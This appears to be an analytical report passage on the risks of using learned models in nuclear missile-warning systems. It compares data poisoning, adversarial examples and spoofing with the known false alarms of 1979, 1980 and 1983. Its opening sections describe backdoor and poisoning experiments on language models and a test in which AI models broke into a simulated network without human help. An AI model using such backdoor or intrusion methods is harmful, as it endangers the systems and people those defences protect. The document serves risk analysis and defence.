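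With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt an existing model to a task.

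Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The model did not switch when they gave it similar phrases, so a tester would have had to know the trigger almost exactly to find the backdoor. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the models in the main experiment behind this result only learned to write gibberish and were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could give a leading model a complicated hidden behaviour. Mislabelling one kind of launch is a fairly simple behaviour, but a launch classifier is a different kind of model, and there appears to be no published test of poisoning on missile-warning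 data.

The training data also comes from different sources. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, at about $60. Infrared recordings of launches are not public, and there are few enough that staff could check each label against other records of the same launch, which is a good defence for real recordings.

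It works less well for simulated data. Someone who altered the simulation program could produce thousands of poisoned examples, and no record of a real launch would exist to contradict them. Developers might also take a model that another organisation had trained on public images and fine-tune it on their own recordings. The same survey describes how supply-chain attacks pass compromised models on to later users in this way. Clean training removed the backdoor only slowly in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so fine-tuning on a clean military archive might not remove an inherited one.

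Poisoning would also avoid some of the difficulty of designing an adversarial example, because an opponent could choose a convenient trigger, such as a brief dip in an engine's brightness, instead of searching for a pattern that fools the model. The opponent would still have to build rockets that reliably produced the dip, and could not easily find out whether the poisoned data had reached the final model.

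### What AI systems can now do inside a network

Breaking into a protected network used to require a skilled team, which limited the number of possible attackers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests that this limit is weakening. On 1 December 2026, the institute, a British government body, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model failed every time. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's previous ones and no deliberately planted way in. No model had beaten even a small, weakly defended network until April that year.

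The conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching or responding, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The newer model's median cost was about $168 per success.

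Getting that first foothold is the hardest step in attacking a closed warning network, and the test largely skipped it, so the result provides little evidence about whether an AI system could cross an air gap. It is more informative about what might happen afterwards. Strong internal controls did not stop the models once they were inside, which supports the advice to assume a breach. These models also run on large banks of computers, so an attacker without an outside connection would have to prepare the steps in advance or bring in a smaller model.

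Other tests found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an evaluation on real software and hardware, the older of the two models solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. Defenders can also use such models to find weaknesses before an opponent does, and they have full access to their own network. Even so, the assumption in RAND's 2022 study that a cyberattack is a separate and demanding operation was reasonable then but is weaker now, at least for networks that resemble a company's.

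### Could the same intruder corrupt rule-based software?

An intruder who can rewrite sensor data could cause a false alarm even in a warning system that doesn't use machine learning. The intruder could insert a complete false missile track, and rule-based software would process it like any other. Stuxnet, for example, attacked conventional control software, changing the speed of centrifuges while sending operators recorded normal readings. Zhang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that small digital changes can fool older image software built on hand-designed features.

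This is a strong reply to anyone who offers network attacks as a reason to exclude learned models. How far it holds depends on where the intruder gets in:

| Point of entry | Does a second kind of sensor still help? | Is rule-based software exposed too? |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's data link | Yes, if the other link is separate | Yes |
| Computer that combines the reports | No | Yes |
| Supplier's software update | Only if the sensors use different suppliers | Yes |
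| Training archive or simulation | Only if the two models learned from separate data | No, because it has no training data |

Only poisoning is specific to learned models, and it is also difficult to detect afterward. Engineers can compare an installed model's parameters with an approved master copy, just as they can with handwritten rules. But if the poisoning happened during training, the master copy also contains the backdoor. Engineers can read handwritten code to look for a malicious rule, but nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading millions of parameters.

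Learned models may also give an intruder a way to hide a missile attack that is harder to detect. To make rule-based software miss a bright plume, the intruder would have to dim it below the threshold or erase it. A learned model might miss the plume after a much smaller change, which software that checks for tampering would be less likely to flag. But the smaller change would leave the plume in the data, and a crew member who looked at the original recording could see it.

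A military that wanted to use learned models could keep some of its sensors' independence by training the infrared and radar models on separate data, buying them from different suppliers and running them on separate networks until people compared the results. It could also use a learned model for one sensor and rules for the other, so that poisoned data could corrupt only one of them. This separation would sacrifice some of the accuracy that makes sensor fusion attractive, because neither model could use the other's data to resolve a doubtful case. Testers would need to attack both channels in the same trial and count how often they failed together, because a shared cause would not show up in separate error rates.

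## Are human judgement and rule-based software harder to deceive?

A government that kept learned models out of attack assessment would still rely on rule-based software and trained crews, which an opponent can also deceive. Adversarial vulnerability is a reason to reject a learned model only if the alternative is less dangerous overall.

Let *a*₀ be the chance that the existing warning system makes a serious accidental error over some period, and *a*₁ the same chance for a system that includes a learned model. Let *r* be the chance that an opponent causes a serious error with a deception that fools only the existing rules and crews, and *m* the chance that an opponent causes one with a deception that works only because of the model. If these probabilities are small, the model makes warning safer when *a*₁ + *m* is less than *a*₀ + *r*. Deceptions that would work on either system add the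 same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison.

Only *a*₀ has left much of a public record, mostly from false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

### Three episodes of false alarm

On 9 November 1979 the display in NORAD's command post showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live system. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

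Newspapers reported that an employee had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was using the simulated attack to test its computers when the data somehow reached the regular display. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

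A faulty 46-cent chip caused the 1980 false alarms. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

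The duty officers suspected a fault from the beginning. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that their boards displayed the sensor readings beside the computer's output, and the sensors had detected nothing. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes two other clues: the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

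The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was a detection error caused by sunlight on clouds. The satellite system, which PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes as new, gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov rejected the warning because he doubted the system and because it reported so few missiles.

| Alarm | What exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
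| 9 November 1979 | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | Doubts within 1 minute; judged false in under 6 |
| 28 May 1980 (same chip) | Display was too brief and odd to believe | 6 seconds |
| 3 June 1980 | No sensor data; random numbers; displays that disagreed | Doubts almost at once; 32 minutes to end the emergency conference |
| 6 June 1980 (same chip) | No sensor data | NORAD rejected it after about 2 minutes; SAC's alert lasted 17 |
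| 26 September 1983 | An officer's judgement | About 5 minutes, by Petrov's later recollection |

The times are approximate. For 1979, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six, and for 1983 there is no official timeline comparable to the American memos.

### Would the same checks catch a deception?

None of these alarms came from an attack by an opponent. They show that the existing system makes serious errors without machine learning, and that people caught all five. But five is a small number. Even if each alarm had an independent 45% chance of getting past the crews, the crews would still catch all five about one time in 20.

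The American alarms also provide little evidence about detection software, because the faults were in a test set-up and a device that relayed messages. Those faults would have remained whether the software used rules or a learned model.

An opponent would try to remove the clues that exposed these errors, such as random numbers or numbers that differed between command posts. The 1979 scenario came closest to a deliberate fake, because it was written to resemble a Soviet attack and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. It failed because it had entered the system at only one point. An intruder who reached the same point would probably have failed too, but one who could alter the sensor data before it reached any of the command posts might have succeeded.

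Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed a larger fake. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, American officers were sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start because tensions with Moscow were low. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors could have had worse results during a serious dispute or a Soviet missile test.

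Crews get a lot of practice with accidental alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences at the command posts in 1979 and the first half of 1980, all about harmless detections or changes to the sensors. Another 147 conferences, about two a week, concerned detections that might have threatened North America. Only four cases went to the next level, and none reached the conference that would have included the president. This record is strong evidence that crews were skilled at recognising natural events and broken equipment, but much weaker evidence that they could recognise fakes, which they had no known chance to practise on.

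The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An opponent could send obviously false data and attack while the crews were looking for the fault. This trick belongs in *c* because it exploits the crews, who would remain if a learned model were added. The Department of Defense memo raises a related worry, that repeated false alarms might cause a real one to be ignored.

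Rule-based systems are easier to repair than learned models because engineers can usually trace the cause of a failure. NORAD changed its line-check messages so that they no longer resembled an attack warning, added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and built a separate site for testing software. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, judged the 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable. But the first repair after the 3 June failure did not prevent another false alarm on 6 June, and GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

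### Tricks that fool people and software alike

Some deceptions work equally well on human analysts and software. Radar transmitters are one example, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who left them out of their tests, saw no reason for an enemy to use one merely to fool a learned model.

In the notation above, these deceptions belong to *c*, which is the same with or without the model. If most practical deceptions are of this kind, *m* is small and a learned model adds little vulnerability. This is a good argument against treating every successful spoof as a failure of AI. However, the transmitters need to track the radar very accurately, and the RAND team did not measure how well they work, leaving that to a specialised study.

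The argument also applies only when an opponent has such a transmitter and it suits their purpose. A weaker opponent might not have one, and a radar transmitter would not help a state hide a rocket's heat from an infrared satellite. A small change that fooled only the classifier could be worth the effort for a state trying to do that.

Some deceptions in RAND's own audio experiments fooled software but not people. One was the altered message about a retreat. A cruder one lowered a recording's sampling rate by 10%, which made the software significantly worse at identifying the speaker, although people could not hear the difference. So *m* is greater than zero for speech software, and there is no obvious reason why it should be zero for missile warning.

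A trick that fools only the model also helps the opponent because people may not notice anything wrong. The errors of June 1980 aroused suspicion because they showed a strange pattern of 2s, but when a learned model is wrong, its output usually looks the same as when it is right, with an ordinary label and perhaps a high confidence score. For example, a classifier that has learned only breeds of dog will assign a breed to a picture of a cat, sometimes with 99% confidence.

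The Soviet software of 1983 also gave a wrong result with high confidence, so this failure is not unique to learned models. Engineers can examine a written rule more closely than a learned model before it is used, but they may still fail to anticipate a condition such as sunlight on clouds.

### Can a reviewer repair the model's mistakes?

Human review should work better against adversarial examples than against spoofing, because a person can often still read the original recording correctly. But a crew member has to see the recording in time and be able to interpret it. The crew could probably interpret a heat plume moving across a satellite image, but they could not interpret a single score that a model has computed from satellites, radars and intelligence reports unless they could also see its inputs.

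The displays of 1980 met these conditions well. An officer could compare the computer's output with the sensor readings on the same board without understanding how the computer worked. A warning command could keep that arrangement after adding a learned model. It would lose the benefit if it replaced the readings with the model's conclusion to save time or reduce clutter, or if it also used a learned model to choose which readings to show.

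Human review is less useful when the model misses something. In RAND's search for hidden equipment, people check the model's positive detections but not everything it rejects, so they never see equipment that has been successfully hidden from the model. If a warning command organised its reviews in the same way, the reviewers could stop some false alarms but could not find a concealed attack.

Random spot checks of the signals a model discards could help people detect a large attack. Suppose a model wrongly discards all 200 missiles in an attack, and people examine a random 1% of what it discards. The chance that they examine at least one of the missiles is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, compared with 1% if there is only one missile. The checks would help only if they happened within minutes and the reviewers recognised the missiles. Checking 1% would also be impractical for a noise filter that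 discards millions of signals. Still, the calculation suggests that a large attack would be hard to hide from a command that did not let the model decide everything its crews saw.

To improve on the model, a reviewer has to reject its wrong outputs more often than its right ones, which requires information or understanding that the model lacks. Suspicion alone doesn't help, because someone who rejected half of all alarms at random would halve the false alarms but also dismiss half of the real attacks.

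### Too little trust and too much

People may also distrust a model's output even when it is correct. Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology in which players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The scenarios added AI to nuclear systems in stages, from early integration to combined data, decision support and targeting. One round included attacks on the decision-support software. The players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice, though the researchers did not measure how much more.

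The players had different reasons for their doubts. The AI specialists asked whether the systems in the scenarios were realistic, while the policymakers tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. Some players argued that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but have no similar sense of when to doubt an algorithm. Others thought people overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence, in which case a preference for human advice could also be a bias.

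Deception made the players' doubts worse. They kept asking how they could know that nobody had poisoned the data, especially when policymakers relied on one system that combined several sources. Wehsener and colleagues note that a loss of credibility could lead policymakers to distrust the system when it was correct and trust it when it was wrong. An opponent might therefore benefit just from a rumour that the data had been poisoned.

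These results do not show that a warning crew would be equally sceptical. The players were discussing invented systems they had never used, in an exercise about the risks of AI. People are more likely to over-rely on a machine after using it and finding it usually right. They worried about automation bias, and the researchers suggest that familiarity may eventually overcome the players' distrust.

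Psychologists have found automation bias in flight simulators, air traffic control, medical decision aids and tasks in which people decide whether to fire on a target. The best-known military case is the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In one incident the system identified a friendly fighter as a missile, and in the other it tracked a missile that did not exist. Neither error required an opponent or deep learning. People can rely too much on rule-based software too, so over-reliance counts against a learned model only to the extent that the model leads to more of it.

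Crews might be less likely to overrule a learned model than rule-based software. If the model makes fewer everyday errors, crews get less practice at overruling it, and it has no readable rules for them to question. But crews might also be more suspicious of a system that nobody can fully explain, as the policymakers in the exercise were. No published experiment appears to have tested missile-warning crews using a learned model while someone tried to deceive it, so the size of either effect is unknown.

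Some players in the exercise wanted to keep the AI systems running during a crisis to measure their accuracy, though they were uncomfortable using the results. But a leader who can see a machine's estimate may find it hard to disregard, even if staff have described it as a test.

### Who decides in practice?

Dependence on a model can shift authority to it without any formal decision. Nuclear strategists use "pre-delegation" to mean giving subordinates advance authority to use weapons, and the idea can also apply to software. Officers may keep the right to reject a model's warning but have no way to check it in the few minutes available. If the model has been right for years, an officer who disagrees with it has to explain why. The real decision may then have been made much earlier, when developers trained the model and commanders chose the threshold for an alarm. All of this could happen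 without the government breaking a pledge of human control.

Supporters of this argument think human uncertainty has been an important safeguard. Petrov doubted the satellites, and the American officers doubted their displays. A crew that believed the model was better than any person might stop doubting it, and people often make less effort when they share a task with others, including machines. But human judgement also causes errors, and tired or frightened officers could have made the wrong choice in any of these incidents. The fact that doubt was useful in those cases does not show that people are generally better at assessing attacks.

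Authority can also shift to written rules that set in advance what people should do. In June 1980, SAC's instructions required the duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, even a doubtful one. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under existing procedures, the conference triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

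But people had written those procedures and could change them. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Nobody writes the detailed behaviour of a learned model. Officials can set its threshold and decide when crews may use it, but they may not know which features of a launch will determine its output. If they don't, the warning depends on behaviour that no official has examined or approved.

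The shift would probably be greatest where learned models are most useful. If a model could track a manoeuvring weapon that neither rule-based software nor the crews could follow, officers would have little basis for disagreeing with it. For a familiar task, such as recognising the plume of a well-known missile, they could compare the model's answer with the software's and with their own reading of the data. If a model is adopted because people cannot do the job, there is therefore less assurance that they will correct its mistakes.

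Technical players in the institute's exercise suggested using models to propose hypotheses rather than to verify them. A crew that treats a label as a hypothesis still has to look for evidence before accepting it, while a crew that treats it as verification has a reason to stop looking. The same classifier could serve either purpose, and its role might change during a real warning. A crew could begin by treating "ICBM attack" as a possibility, run out of time to test it, and pass it to the president as their assessment.
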